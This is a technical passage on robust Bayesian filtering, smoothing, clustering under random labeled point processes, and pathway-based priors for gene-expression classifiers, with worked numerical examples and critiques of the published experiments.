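The filter corrects its prediction by K_k z_k and moves it forward with F. It also updates the average error covariance:

> x̂_{k+1} = F(x̂_k + K_k z_k)
>
> P̄_{k+1} = F(I − K_k M) P̄_k Fᵀ + Q̄

If the signal in the small example stays constant and the engineer observes it twice, F and M are 1 and Q is 0. The first gain is 1/(1 + 2.25) = .308, as before, and the average error falls from 1 to .692. The second gain is .692/(.692 + 2.25) = .235, and the average error falls to .529. The engineer can calculate all the gains in advance, because they depend on the prior and not on the observations.

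The recursion depends on F and M being known. If F were uncertain, the engineer could still average the correlations and find the best linear filter, but that filter might no longer have this simple form. For example, if a signal's correlation with its own past decays at one of two possible rates, the averaged correlation is a sum of two decaying curves, and a filter has to track two hidden quantities to reproduce it.

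### Learning about the noise from the observations

The IBR filter does not update its prior distribution over the noise parameters as observations arrive. In *Optimal Bayesian Kalman Filtering With Prior Update*, Dehghannasiri, Esfahani and colleagues (2018) replaced this prior with the posterior given the observations so far. Their optimal Bayesian Kalman filter uses the same equations as the IBR filter, with R̄ and Q̄ averaged over the posterior.

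In the same year, Dehghannasiri, Qian and Dougherty (2018), in *A Bayesian robust Kalman smoothing framework for state-space models*, extended the method to smoothing. A smoother works on a stored recording, so its estimate for each moment can use later observations as well as earlier ones. The optimal Bayesian Kalman smoother makes three passes:

1. It uses the whole recording to calculate the posterior averages of Q and R.
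2. It runs the Kalman filter forwards with these averages.
3. It works backwards from the last observation, correcting each estimate in the light of the one after it.

The third pass multiplies the latest revision to the estimate at time k + 1 by an effective smoothing gain and adds the result to the estimate at time k. This gain is again calculated with the ordinary formula, using averaged covariances.

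The first pass takes most of the computation. The posterior has no simple formula, so the computer draws noise parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, as in the RNA sequencing classifier. For every draw, it goes through the recording once to calculate how probable the observations would be. With the 10,000 draws and 15 observations that Dehghannasiri and colleagues used in their main tests, that is about 150,000 steps, compared with about 30 for the forward and backward passes together. In their timings, which covered 4 to 50 observations and 5,000 to 15,000 draws, running time grew roughly in proportion to each. Beyond a certain number, extra draws improved accuracy only slightly.

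A live filter has a harder task because it must update the posterior after every observation. In *An Overdispersed Black-Box Variational Bayesian–Kalman Filter with Inaccurate Noise Second-Order Statistics* (2021), Cao, Zhang and colleagues point out that the optimal Bayesian Kalman filter starts again from the first observation each time, and they call the amount of computation "catastrophic" for long sequences or large matrices. After 50 observations, the filter has taken 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps for each draw, compared with the smoother's 50.

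Cao and colleagues replaced the random draws from the posterior with variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution, in their case a Gaussian, until it is close to the posterior. They also avoided recalculating the earlier error covariances by making another approximation. Their filter is still slow when there are many observations, so they suggest skipping the noise calculation once its result has stabilized.

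Skipping it would be risky if the noise level drifted. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) analyses filters that gradually discount old evidence about the noise, and shows that the faster such a filter follows a change, the more its noise estimate fluctuates when nothing is changing. Other recent work, such as *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024), returns to worst-case design.

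### Tracking a vehicle and inferring a gene network

Dehghannasiri and colleagues tested the smoother on a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions at a nearly constant speed. The hidden vector contained the vehicle's two positions and two velocities, and each recording had 15 observations, one per time step. They fixed the strength of the process noise at 2 and gave the observation noise variance, r, a uniform prior from .25 to 5.

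The IBR smoother in this test is the ordinary smoother for the average variance, r = 2.625. The minimax smoother is the one for r = 5, since more noise means more error for any fixed smoother. Each smoother's error was averaged over 300 simulations, with 10 recordings for each of 30 true values of r. The optimal Bayesian smoother had a lower average error than both, and its error was close to that of a smoother given the true r.

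They obtained the same ranking in 2,000 simulations where both kinds of noise were uncertain and the process noise strength was between 3 and 5. With only a few observations, the optimal Bayesian smoother was hardly better than the IBR smoother, because the posterior was still close to the prior. As the number of observations grew from 6 to 50, the optimal Bayesian smoother's error approached that of the smoother given the true noise levels.

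When the true r was 4, minimax did better than IBR. It was designed for a noise level closer to the true one, while the IBR smoother gave the observations too much weight. The optimal Bayesian smoother still did well because it could estimate the high noise level from the recording.

The second test used a smoother to estimate how the 12 genes in a yeast network influence one another. The 54 unknown coefficients that describe these influences took the place of the vehicle's position and velocity. The smoother received 12 measurements of gene activity at each of 15 time points, and the variance of the measurement noise lay somewhere between .25 and 6. Over 600 simulations, the optimal Bayesian smoother again had a lower average error than the IBR and minimax smoothers.

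In these experiments, the average noise level was one of the states, so MCBR would have chosen the same smoother as IBR. The results therefore measure the value of learning from the observations, not of dropping the restriction to state-optimal designs. Dehghannasiri and colleagues did not compare against the obvious competitors, adaptive smoothers that estimate the noise without a prior. The gene data were synthetic, generated from known equations for the network.

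They calculated the errors from a formula that takes the true noise levels and the levels a smoother assumes. The formula gives a fixed smoother's average error over all recordings with the true noise levels. It doesn't measure the error on the recording from which the smoother learned its noise levels, which could differ from the average if that recording is short.

### The parallel with classification

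Dehghannasiri and colleagues treat robust filtering and robust classification as two cases of one method, in which the designer puts averaged quantities into the solution for a known model. The items correspond as follows:

| | Classification | Linear filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Classifier | Wiener or Kalman filter |
| Cost | Probability of misclassification | Mean squared error |
| What the designer averages | Class-conditional densities and class shares | Power spectra, or noise covariances |
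| Why averaging works | With the classifier fixed, the error is linear in the probabilities | With the filter fixed, the error is linear in the correlations |
| Ordinary solution that keeps its form | Bayes classifier | Wiener or Kalman formula |
| Average over the prior | IBR classifier | IBR filter |
| Average over the posterior | Optimal Bayesian classifier | Optimal Bayesian Kalman filter |
| Best among | All classifiers | Linear filters only |

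Classification and filtering differ in the last row. Averaged densities are enough to compare classifiers of any form, but averaged spectra only allow comparisons among linear filters, which a nonlinear filter may outperform.

With known Gaussian signals and noise, this limit does no harm because the best filter of any kind is linear, but when the noise is uncertain, the best filter can be nonlinear. In the example with one observation, suppose that the signal and both possible kinds of noise are Gaussian with mean zero. Smaller readings make low noise more likely, so the best estimate gives them more weight. It multiplies a reading of 1 by .48, a reading of 3 by .29 and a reading of 5 by .20. Its average error is .663, compared with .692 for the IBR filter, which multiplies every reading by .308. Knowing the noise level each time would reduce the average error to .567.

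The optimal Bayesian Kalman methods are also nonlinear in practice, because the observations affect the noise averages and therefore the gains, but they don't reach the lowest error either. After a reading of 1, the posterior probability of low noise is .59, so the average noise variance is 1.93 and the gain is 1/2.93 = .34. Repeating this calculation for every reading gives an average error of .683.

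The results differ because the optimal Bayesian smoother averages the noise variances and then calculates one gain, while the best estimate averages the gains for the two noise levels. Those gains are .667 and .2, and weights of .59 and .41 give an average of .48. In a longer problem, the best estimate requires running an ordinary Kalman filter for each candidate noise level and averaging the outputs according to the posterior. When one linear filter can't handle the range of conditions, Sternad and Ahlén suggest the simpler method of designing a robust filter for each part of the range and using the data to choose among them.

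"Optimal" is therefore a weaker claim for these Kalman filters than for the optimal Bayesian classifier. The classifier learns from labelled objects and then labels a new one, so the designer can average over everything that might be true of the new object. A filter has to learn about the noise from the same observations it is filtering. The criterion in the Kalman papers uses those observations to weight the possible noise levels, but then averages the error over all the signals and noise that each level could produce, including those the observations have already ruled out.

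## Robust clusterers, 2004 to 2018

Designers of robust filters and classifiers could average the mean squared error or the probability of misclassification over the states. Most clustering algorithms had no comparable measure of error. In *Clustering algorithms do not learn, but they can be learned*, Brun and Dougherty (2005) attributed this to the lack of a probabilistic theory of clustering. They had proposed one in 2004, in which a random process generates the points and their hidden labels. A clusterer's error is then the proportion of points that it puts in the wrong cluster. In 2018, Dalton and colleagues used this theory to define minimax, MCBR and IBR clusterers.

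### Why clustering lacked an error

The k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. A low average means the clusters are compact, but they may still be wrong. With enough centres, the average falls to zero because every point can have its own centre.

Researchers who don't know the true labels often judge a clustering by a validity index. The silhouette index, for example, compares each point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster with its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. In *Clustering Algorithms*, Dalton, Ballarin and Brun (2009) review a study that compared many validity indices with the true error on simulated data. When the clusters were complicated, the indices that need no labels failed to predict the error.

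Some researchers doubt that a clustering problem has a correct answer. Dalton, Benalcazar Palacios and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Clustering Operators for Known Random Labeled Point Processes*, quote A. K. Jain's view that the same data may need to be divided differently for different purposes. They reply that a probabilistic theory makes clustering "an objective operation". This holds only once someone has chosen the point process. A shop could group its customers by where they live or by what they buy, and each purpose implies different hidden labels. The theory can be used to find the best partition for either set of labels, but the shop has to choose the set.

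### Random labeled point processes

A random labeled point process (RLPP) is a probability model that generates a set of points and their hidden labels. For example, it might choose two centres at random, scatter five points around each, and label the points 1 or 2 according to their centre. The clusterer receives the ten points without labels. Two points belong to the same cluster if the process gave them the same label.

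A partition divides the points into clusters without numbering the clusters. For example, abc/d is the partition that puts points a, b and c in one cluster and d in another. The mismatch cost between two partitions is the proportion of points whose cluster numbers differ, when the clusters are numbered to make this proportion as small as possible. The mismatch cost is 1/4 between abc/d and ab/cd, since only c has to move, and 1/2 between abc/d and abd/c.

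For a given set of points, the partition error is the average mismatch cost between the chosen partition P and the true one:

> error of P = Σ over partitions Q of cost(P, Q) × (probability that Q is the true partition, given the points)

A clusterer's clustering error is its average partition error over all the point sets that the process might generate. The Bayes clusterer is the one with the lowest such error. It handles each point set separately, much as a Bayes classifier handles each feature value, and returns the partition with the lowest error for that set.

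Suppose the true partition of four points is abc/d with probability .40, abd/c with probability .35 or ab/cd with probability .25.

| Chosen partition | Probability of being true | Cost if abc/d is true | Cost if abd/c is true | Cost if ab/cd is true | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc/d | .40 | 0 | .50 | .25 | .2375 |
| abd/c | .35 | .50 | 0 | .25 | .2625 |
| ab/cd | .25 | .25 | .25 | 0 | .1875 |

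The least probable of the three partitions is the best answer because it never has more than one point wrong, whereas the most probable has two points wrong 35% of the time. The other five partitions into at most two clusters have expected errors of 0.3125 or more.

The partition with the lowest expected error can even be one that is certainly wrong. Suppose the designer knows that each cluster has two points, and considers ab/cd, ac/bd and ad/bc equally likely. Choosing any of these puts two of the four points in the wrong cluster with probability 2/3, so the expected error is 1/3. The partition abc/d cannot be true, but it has one point wrong in every case, so its expected error is 1/4.

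### From points to partition probabilities

The designer computes the partition probabilities with Bayes' rule. In the simplest kind of RLPP, called separable, the process draws the labels first, then the parameters of each cluster, and then the points. Given the points, the probability of a labeling is proportional to its prior probability times the density of the points under that labeling, where the density is averaged over the unknown parameters. The probability of a partition is the sum of the probabilities of all labelings that differ only in how they number its clusters.

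Dalton, Benalcazar Palacios and colleagues (2015), in *Analytic Representation of Bayes Labeling and Bayes Clustering Operators*, worked out the solution for Gaussian clusters. If the designer knows the cluster sizes and uses the same prior constants for every cluster, the result is

> P(labeling, given the points) ∝ product over clusters y of |S*_y|^(−(κ + n_y)/2)

where n_y is the number of points in cluster y and |·| is the determinant. S*_y is the updated scale matrix from the Gaussian classifier model, calculated from the points in that cluster. It is small when the points are close together and near the expected centre, so compact clusters get a high probability.

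For example, take the points −2, −1, 1 and 2, with two points in each cluster. Let the expected centre be 0, and let S = 1, ν = 1 and κ = 3. For the cluster {−2, −1}, the squared distances from the cluster's mean sum to .5, and the mean's distance from 0 adds (2/3) × 1.5² = 1.5, so S* = 1 + .5 + 1.5 = 3.

| Partition | S* in the two clusters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {−2, −1} and {1, 2} | 3 and 3 | .904 |
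| {−2, 2} and {−1, 1} | 9 and 3 | .058 |
| {−2, 1} and {−1, 2} | 5.67 and 5.67 | .038 |

The first partition is the best answer, with an expected error of .096 × ½ = .048.

A designer who has labelled examples but no model can train a clusterer. Brun and Dougherty adapted the nearest-neighbour classifier to use whole labelled point sets as training examples. Given a new set, their clusterer finds the most similar training sets and uses those sets' labels to divide the new points. Dalton, Ballarin and Brun report that, with enough training sets, such clusterers did better in simulations than all the classical algorithms tested.

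### The three robust clusterers

When the designer is unsure of the process, each state θ is a different RLPP, and the state-optimal clusterer is the Bayes clusterer for that state. Dalton and colleagues define the minimax, MCBR and IBR clusterers by the same formulas as before, with the clustering error as the loss.

To see the difference in the four-point example, suppose that states A and B are equally likely and that the process always generates these four points, so a clusterer is just a choice of partition. In A, the true partition is abc/d with probability .8 and ab/cd with probability .2. In B, it is abd/c with probability .7 and ab/cd with probability .3. Averaging over the states gives the same .40, .35 and .25 as before.

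| Partition | Error in A | Error in B | Worst error | Average error | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc/d | .050 | .425 | .425 | .2375 | Restricted minimax and MCBR |
| abd/c | .450 | .075 | .450 | .2625 | None |
| ab/cd | .200 | .175 | .200 | .1875 | IBR |

As in the medical test, the IBR clusterer is optimal in neither state, but it has the lowest average error and the lowest worst-case error. Choosing only among clusterers that are optimal in one of the states more than doubles the worst-case error in this example.

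### One process in place of many

Dalton and colleagues prove that the designer can replace the whole uncertainty class with a single effective RLPP. The proof describes how to construct it:

1. Draw a state θ from the prior.
2. Draw the points and labels from that state's process.
3. Discard θ and keep only the points and labels.

The effective process is itself a random process that generates labelled points. By the law of total expectation, a clusterer's error on this process equals its error in each state, averaged over the prior. The clusterer with the lowest error on the effective process is therefore the IBR clusterer.

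Constructing the effective random labelled point process (RLPP) is like averaging the class densities for a classifier, but the designer has to average over whole point sets. Suppose a cluster's centre is at −5 or 5 with equal probability. The averaged density of a single point has peaks at both places, and two points drawn independently from it would fall on opposite sides half the time. In the effective RLPP, points from the same cluster share a centre, so they fall on the same side.

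Dalton and colleagues write the effective label probabilities as an average of each state's label probabilities given the points. Because the points are also evidence about the state, the weights must be the probabilities of the states after seeing the points. In the four-point example, if the process can also generate other point sets and this one is three times as likely in A as in B, the weights are .75 and .25. The best partition is then abc/d, with an error of .144 against .194 for ab/cd. With the prior weights, the designer would choose the wrong partition. The formula for separable processes already uses the correct weights, since it multiplies each state's prior by the probability density of the points in that state.

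An IBR clusterer therefore uses the information the points give about the state, unlike the IBR Kalman filter, whose gains depend only on the prior.

For separable processes, the IBR designer also doesn't have to distinguish between uncertainty about the state and randomness within it, because only the joint prior on all the unknown quantities matters. The minimax and model-constrained Bayesian rules do depend on this distinction. If the designer treats the cluster centres as part of the state instead of as random draws within it, the set of state-optimal clusterers changes, and so does the worst case.

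### The algorithm

For a separable process, the IBR algorithm works through the following steps:

1. List every partition of the n points into at most the allowed number of clusters.
2. For each labeling, multiply its prior probability by the density of the points under that labeling, averaged over the states and the cluster parameters.
3. Rescale the results to sum to 1, and add up the labelings that give the same partition.
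4. For every candidate partition, calculate its mismatch cost against every partition that could be true, and take the average weighted by probability.
5. Return the candidate with the lowest average.

The number of costs grows very quickly with the number of points. With ten points in two clusters of five, there are 126 possible true partitions and 512 candidates, which gives 64,512 costs. The candidates include partitions with the wrong cluster sizes because, as in the example above, one of those may be the best answer. With 20 points in two clusters of ten, there are 92,378 possible true partitions and 524,288 candidates, which gives about 48 billion costs. Dalton and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 points.

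For larger sets, they used an approximation that finds the most probable partition of ten randomly chosen points, extends it to the remaining points with a quadratic classifier, and then repeatedly looks for a more probable partition by moving up to two points at a time. They repeated this from ten starting subsets and kept the most probable partition. The approximation therefore looks for the partition most likely to be exactly right, which in the four-point example is not the one with the lowest expected error.

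### The Gaussian experiment

Dalton and colleagues first tested the method on two Gaussian clusters of equal size, in 1, 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, with 10 or 100 points in total. A state was a pair of covariance matrices, and the cluster centres were random within each state. For each combination of dimension and number of points, they drew 1,000 states from the prior and generated one point set from each.

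The competing methods were k-means, fuzzy c-means (a version of k-means in which points can belong partly to several clusters), three kinds of hierarchical clustering, and two methods based on Gaussian mixtures. One of these, expectation maximization (EM), estimates the mixture's parameters and assigns each point to its most probable cluster. The other samples partitions by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and chooses one that represents them well.

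With ten points, the researchers could compute the exact IBR clusterer, which by definition has the lowest average error under the prior. In 100 and 1,000 dimensions, the exact and approximate IBR clusterers made almost no mistakes, while every other method had an error of at least 10%. With 100 points in fewer than 100 dimensions, EM did almost as well as the approximate IBR clusterer.

The IBR clusterer was given the correct prior and the equal cluster sizes. To see how much the prior constants mattered, Dalton and colleagues also ran "informed" versions of EM and MCMC with the correct constants. Informed MCMC did much better than ordinary MCMC, so some of the original gap came from the prior. But with ten points, even informed EM performed only about as well as k-means. The researchers suggest that the software chose overly simple covariance models because it could not estimate full ones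 from so few points. They also point out that EM and MCMC estimate the cluster densities, which is harder than finding a good partition.

These comparisons do not fully separate the value of the IBR rule from the value of its prior knowledge. The informed versions are described as having the prior constants but not the cluster sizes. MCMC also chose its partition using a different loss from the one used for scoring. Some of the failures in high dimensions were software failures. With 100 points in 100 dimensions, MCMC put every point in one cluster in 913 of the 1,000 runs, and informed MCMC alternated between the two labels in 849.

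The main disadvantage of the approximation was that it was slow. With 100 points, it took about 4 seconds in one dimension and 4 minutes in 1,000 dimensions, while k-means took at most about a hundredth of a second.

### Sorting images of photographic crystals

The second experiment used simulated images of the silver-halide crystals in photographic film. Each image contained 1,000 triangles and rods. The images came from two groups that differed in grain size and in the proportion of triangles, and the task was to separate ten images into these groups.

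The researchers applied morphological openings to each image with vertical and horizontal lines of increasing length, which remove the smaller grains first. They used four numbers as features to summarise how quickly the grains disappeared as the lines lengthened. These features are approximately Gaussian when each image contains many grains, and the researchers derived formulas for their means and covariances.

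The proportion of triangles was between .45 and .55 in the first group, and the proportion of rods in the second group was the same. The state determined the scale of the grain sizes in each group. There were ten equally likely states, with 500 sets of images for each. The table gives the average error over all 5,000 sets.

| Method | Groups of 5 and 5 | Groups of 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | .1239 | .1351 |
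| EM | .2890 | .2904 |
| Fuzzy c-means | .2899 | .2924 |
| k-means | .2938 | .2952 |
| Hierarchical, complete linkage | .3086 | .3079 |
| Hierarchical, average linkage | .3223 | .3224 |
| Hierarchical, single linkage | .3477 | .3488 |
| Random partition | .3786 | .3799 |
| MCMC | .4858 | .3956 |

The IBR clusterer had less than half the error of EM, the next best method, and the lowest error in all ten states. All the methods did worst when the grain sizes in the two groups had nearly the same scale. MCMC did worse than random. Putting all ten images in one cluster would give errors of .5 and .4, so MCMC was probably doing that most of the time.

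The IBR clusterer again used knowledge that its rivals lacked: the formulas for the features, the exact range of triangle proportions and grain sizes, and the number of images in each group. The researchers did not test rivals with the same knowledge, because the standard priors for EM and MCMC do not suit this kind of uncertainty. The difference between .1239 and .2890 therefore reflects both the knowledge and the method. In one respect, this experiment was slightly less favourable to IBR than the Gaussian one, because IBR's Gaussian model of the features was only approximately correct.

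Dalton and colleagues did not compute a minimax or MCBR clusterer in either experiment because of the computation required. IBR's average advantage over MCBR follows from the definitions, but the experiments do not show how large it is in clustering, or how much worst-case protection a minimax clusterer would add.

### A test on real tumours

A follow-up, *Optimal clustering with missing values*, tested the approach on real RNA sequencing data from 97 breast tumours and 97 matched normal samples, using a prior that did not come from the true distribution. In each of 40 repetitions, the researchers drew 20 samples, treated 15% of the values as missing, and clustered the samples using ten genes. They set the prior constants from 90 other genes, without using the labels.

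The usual approach to missing values is to fill them in before clustering. The researchers instead included the missing values in the RLPP, so that the partition probabilities average over their possible values. Both the exact method and its two approximations had lower error than all the competing methods. This is better evidence of practical value than the earlier simulations, although the method was still given the number of samples from each group.

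In simulations with 20 points, the approximations were usually almost as accurate as the exact method. They were noticeably less accurate when the clusters were unequal in size and many values were missing. With 70 points, only one approximation was fast enough to run, and it still did better than the competing methods. Dalton and colleagues report that similar approximations give good results with up to 10,000 points.

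### Other ways to score a partition

In 1978, long before the RLPP theory, Binder proposed choosing the partition with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. The Bayes clusterer uses the same principle with a different loss function. Wade and Ghahramani (2015) compare three loss functions for partitions in *Bayesian cluster analysis*.

The 0–1 loss counts any mistake as a complete failure, so the most probable partition minimizes the expected loss. Wade and Ghahramani object that this loss treats a partition with one point wrong as being as bad as one with many points wrong. The most probable partition is also hard to find. Ten points have 115,975 possible partitions if the number of clusters is unrestricted, and 20 points have about 52 trillion. In many applications, an MCMC sampler never visits the same partition twice.

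Binder's loss counts the pairs of points that are together in one partition and apart in the other. To minimise its expected value, the designer needs only the probability that the two points in each pair belong together, and can estimate it from MCMC draws.

The variation of information measures the difference in bits:

> VI = H(P) + H(Q) − 2 I(P, Q)

Here H(P) is the entropy of partition P, the uncertainty about which cluster a randomly chosen point belongs to. I(P, Q) is how much knowing the point's cluster in one partition reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other.

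The next table gives the expected losses in the four-point example. It includes ab/c/d, a partition into three clusters that has no chance of being true.

| Chosen partition | 0–1 loss | Mismatch cost | Binder's loss (pairs) | Variation of information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc/d | .60 | .2375 | 2.15 | .78 |
| abd/c | .65 | .2625 | 2.35 | .85 |
| ab/cd | .75 | .1875 | 2.25 | .89 |
| ab/c/d | 1.00 | .2500 | 1.75 | .64 |

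The 0–1 loss selects abc/d, the mismatch cost selects ab/cd, and Binder's loss and the variation of information both select ab/c/d. Points a and b are certainly in the same cluster, but every other pair is more likely to be apart, so Binder's loss favours putting c and d in separate clusters of their own. If the designer allows only two clusters, Binder's loss and the variation of information both select abc/d.

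*Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) reports that Binder's loss tends to split clusters and can produce very small extra ones, especially at the boundary between clusters. The variation of information treats splitting and merging more evenly, but it also splits in this small example.

Dalton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the mismatch cost. First, they define it on partitions instead of labels, so the numbering of the clusters doesn't matter. This is not much of an advantage, since Binder already required losses to be unaffected by the numbering. Second, and more convincingly, the expected mismatch cost is the expected proportion of misclustered points, which is easy to interpret. *Bayesian Sparse Gaussian Mixture Model for Clustering in High Dimensions* uses the same measure in its theoretical results.

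The right loss depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to know which genes work together may care about how many pairs of genes are grouped wrongly, while a doctor sorting patients may care about how many are placed in the wrong group. Dalton (2015), in *A risk-based approach to optimal clustering under random labeled point processes*, developed a general risk-based version of the Bayes clusterer, which lets a designer keep the same point process and change only the loss. A 2018 *Discussion of the article "Bayesian cluster analysis"* calls the choice of loss, and how to compute the best partition for it, "still very open".

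That discussion and *Optimal Bayesian estimators for latent variable cluster models* (2016) describe search methods for any loss that depends only on how many points each pair of clusters has in common. The mismatch cost is such a loss, so a designer could in principle use MCMC to draw partitions from the effective process, then search for the partition with the lowest average mismatch cost without listing them all.

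### When the mixture model is wrong

Faster computation does not correct wrong assumptions about cluster shape. A Gaussian mixture can fit one skewed cluster with several Gaussians, so the designer sees several clusters where there is one. More data can make this worse because they justify a closer fit. *Consistency of Graphical Model-based Clustering* (2024) cites a proof by Cai, Campbell and Broderick that, even with a slight error in the model, the posterior of a finite mixture does not settle on any finite number of clusters as the data accumulate.

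Two recent simulations show the effect in ordinary samples. *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) generated 1,000 points from four Gaussian clusters with two features each. Three sampling methods that assumed the features were uncorrelated within each cluster all found five. In *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), fitting a Gaussian mixture to skewed data with three clusters produced five. Replacing the Gaussian likelihood with one based on Huber's loss, which gives less weight to distant points, recovered the correct number.

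The IBR experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers fixed the number of clusters at two and gave the clusterer their sizes. A designer who lacks that information could include different cluster shapes and numbers of clusters in the uncertainty class. The average then covers a wider range of processes, but the true shape must still be close to one in the class.

*Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (Li and Wade, 2026) clusters data without specifying the shapes of the clusters. The method starts with an estimate of the density of the data and repeatedly simulates further observations from it, updating the estimate after each one. Every run ends with a slightly different density. The method then keeps the points where the density is high, links those that are close together, and treats each connected group as a cluster. It leaves the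 remaining points unclustered as noise. The runs are independent, so they can run in parallel on many computers.

This approach works well for irregular shapes such as rings, but it also changes the definition of a cluster. If two equally common Gaussian groups have the same spread and their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, their combined density has a single peak. They are two clusters in an RLPP, but a method that looks for separate regions of high density should find one.

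No method can reliably separate such groups. Even when the centres are known and lie two standard deviations apart, the best possible rule mislabels 16% of the points, and at half a standard deviation it mislabels 40%. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) concludes that methods that confidently assign every point to a cluster are necessarily fragile when the signal is this weak.

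Li and Wade also report several representative partitions instead of one, each weighted by the share of the posterior it represents. They choose the set that minimizes the average loss between a posterior draw and its nearest representative. In the four-point example with the mismatch cost, the best pair is abc/d and abd/c, which reduces the average cost from .1875 to .0625. The best single partition, ab/cd, is not in the pair because it was a compromise between these two more probable partitions, and the designer can now report both.

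## Where the prior comes from and what a wrong one costs

The main objection to averaging is that someone has to choose the prior, and a different choice can produce a different classifier. In the two-bin medical test, the IBR choice is "always 1" if the probability of state A is below .40, "0 then 1" if it is between .40 and 6/7, and "always 0" above that. Two designers who differ only in the probability they assign to A could therefore choose classifiers that give every patient opposite labels.

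A wrong prior does no harm if it leads to the same classifier as the correct prior. Suppose that many clinics use the test and that 70% of them serve populations like A. A designer who assumes 50% still chooses "0 then 1", so the average error stays at .435. A designer who assumes 90% chooses "always 0", which raises the average error to .490, and one who assumes 30% chooses "always 1", which raises it to .510.

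Small mistakes in the prior matter less when the classifier can change gradually. In the earlier example with one threshold, the class-1 mean is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the best threshold is 1.05. A designer who gives the lower mean a probability of .7 would set the threshold at .82 and add .004 to the average error. With a probability of .9, the mistake in the prior is twice as large, the threshold is .60, and the extra error is .016, almost four times as large.

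These figures depend on there being a correct prior to compare with. That makes sense for clinics, because someone could count them. If A and B are rival theories about a single population, only one of them is true and there is no frequency to check the prior against. The designer can then defend the prior only by citing the knowledge it is based on.

### Turning gene pathways into a prior

Jeffreys' prior is a standard choice for assuming as little as possible, and it treats all the bins of a discrete classifier alike. Biologists know a good deal about which genes switch others on and off, but this prior makes no use of that knowledge.

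Boluki, Esfahani and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating biological prior knowledge for Bayesian learning via maximal knowledge-driven information priors*, developed a way to turn biological knowledge into a prior, which they call a maximal knowledge-driven information prior (MKDIP). Each gene is either on or off, each pattern of on and off genes is a bin, and the bin probabilities have a Dirichlet prior whose parameters act like counts of imaginary observations.

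Suppose that gene G switches on gene H. The two genes give four bins, and two of them have G on. Under a Dirichlet prior with constants α,

> average of P(H on, given G on) = α(G on, H on) / [α(G on, H on) + α(G on, H off)]

If both constants are 2, the average is .5, as if we knew nothing about the two genes. If they are 3.6 and .4, the average is .9, but the number of imaginary observations is still 4.

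Why not set the average to 1? Other conditions in the cell can stop G from working, and genes outside the model can turn H on without it. Published pathways can also be wrong or contradict each other. Boluki and colleagues therefore require only that each such average be at least 1 − ε, where ε is an allowance that the optimisation can increase at a price. They choose the Dirichlet constants and the allowances together:

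> minimise λ₁ × (cost of the prior) + λ₂ × (ε₁ + ε₂ + …)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The "cost of the prior" comes in three versions. MKDIP-E uses negative entropy, which keeps the prior as spread out as the constraints allow. MKDIP-D also favours states in which the data would be less random. MKDIP-R instead favours states that fit part of the training data.

The constraints can differ between healthy and cancerous cells. In the network that controls cell division, the gene CycE is on when E2F is on and Rb is off. Rb is not measured, so in healthy cells the designer knows only that CycE should be off when E2F is off. In the cancerous cells, a mutation keeps Rb off, so the designer also knows that CycE should be on when E2F is on.

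### What pathway knowledge was worth

Boluki and colleagues first tested the priors on simulated data from this network. Class 0 was the normal network, and in class 1 three genes were stuck in the off position. The classifiers used seven of the ten genes, which gives 128 bins. With 30 training points, 15 from each class, most bins are empty and the prior largely determines their labels. The table gives the average error over 800 repetitions, with the two classes equally likely. The Bayes error was .265.

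| Method | 30 points | 90 points | 150 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBC with Jeffreys' prior | .371 | .326 | .308 |
| Random forest | .336 | .302 | .293 |
| Support vector machine | .336 | .298 | .294 |
| OBC with MKDIP-R | .321 | .297 | .292 |

With Jeffreys' prior, the OBC did worse than two standard methods that use no biological knowledge. With MKDIP-R, it did better than both, but its lead over the random forest was only about .001 by 150 points. The simulation measures the value of correct knowledge, because the constraints came from the same rules that generated the data, and the researchers also assumed they knew the largest bin probability in each class to within 5%.

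MKDIP-R also departs from the usual meaning of "prior". It built the prior from ten training points per class, then updated it with all the points, including those ten. In the smallest samples, this meant counting two-thirds of the data twice.

The designer has to choose how strongly to hold the prior as well as what it should favour. In a Dirichlet prior, the strength is the total number of imaginary observations. A second simulation used three genes from a pathway around the tumour-suppressor gene TP53, with 60% of samples from class 0 and only 15 training points. MKDIP-E had an error of .292 when the researchers supplied the best strength, compared with .311 for Jeffreys' prior, but its error rose to .334 when they estimated the strength from the 15 points. The same biological knowledge therefore helped or hurt depending on the strength, which the biology does not determine. With 75 points,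 the two priors gave practically the same error.

The third test used real gene activity data from the tumours of 407 patients with one of two types of lung cancer. The researchers chose eight genes in relevant pathways and converted each gene's activity to on or off. They trained the classifiers on a random sample of patients, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 400 times for each sample size.

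| Method | 34 patients | 74 | 114 | 134 | 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four standard methods | .176 | .157 | .147 | .143 | .137 |
| OBC with Jeffreys' prior | .177 | .157 | .148 | .143 | .137 |
| OBC with the best earlier pathway prior | .143 | .129 | .116 | .108 | .100 |
| OBC with the best MKDIP | .140 | .127 | .116 | .108 | .100 |

With 34 patients, the OBC with an MKDIP did about as well as the OBC with Jeffreys' prior did with 134 to 174. In this problem, pathway knowledge made up for having at least 100 fewer patients. The group's earlier, simpler pathway priors did nearly as well as the MKDIPs, so most of the gain came from using the pathways at all.

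In Boluki and colleagues' lung cancer results, the gap between the MKDIP and Jeffreys' prior was .037 with both 34 and 174 patients. These results do not show that prior knowledge helps especially when the sample is small, as they conclude, though with 256 bins even 174 patients may count as a small sample.

They prepared these data in a flawed way. They appear to have fitted the boundary between "on" and "off" separately for each of the two cancer types, which nobody could do for a new patient whose type is unknown. Every method used the same converted data, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the error rates.

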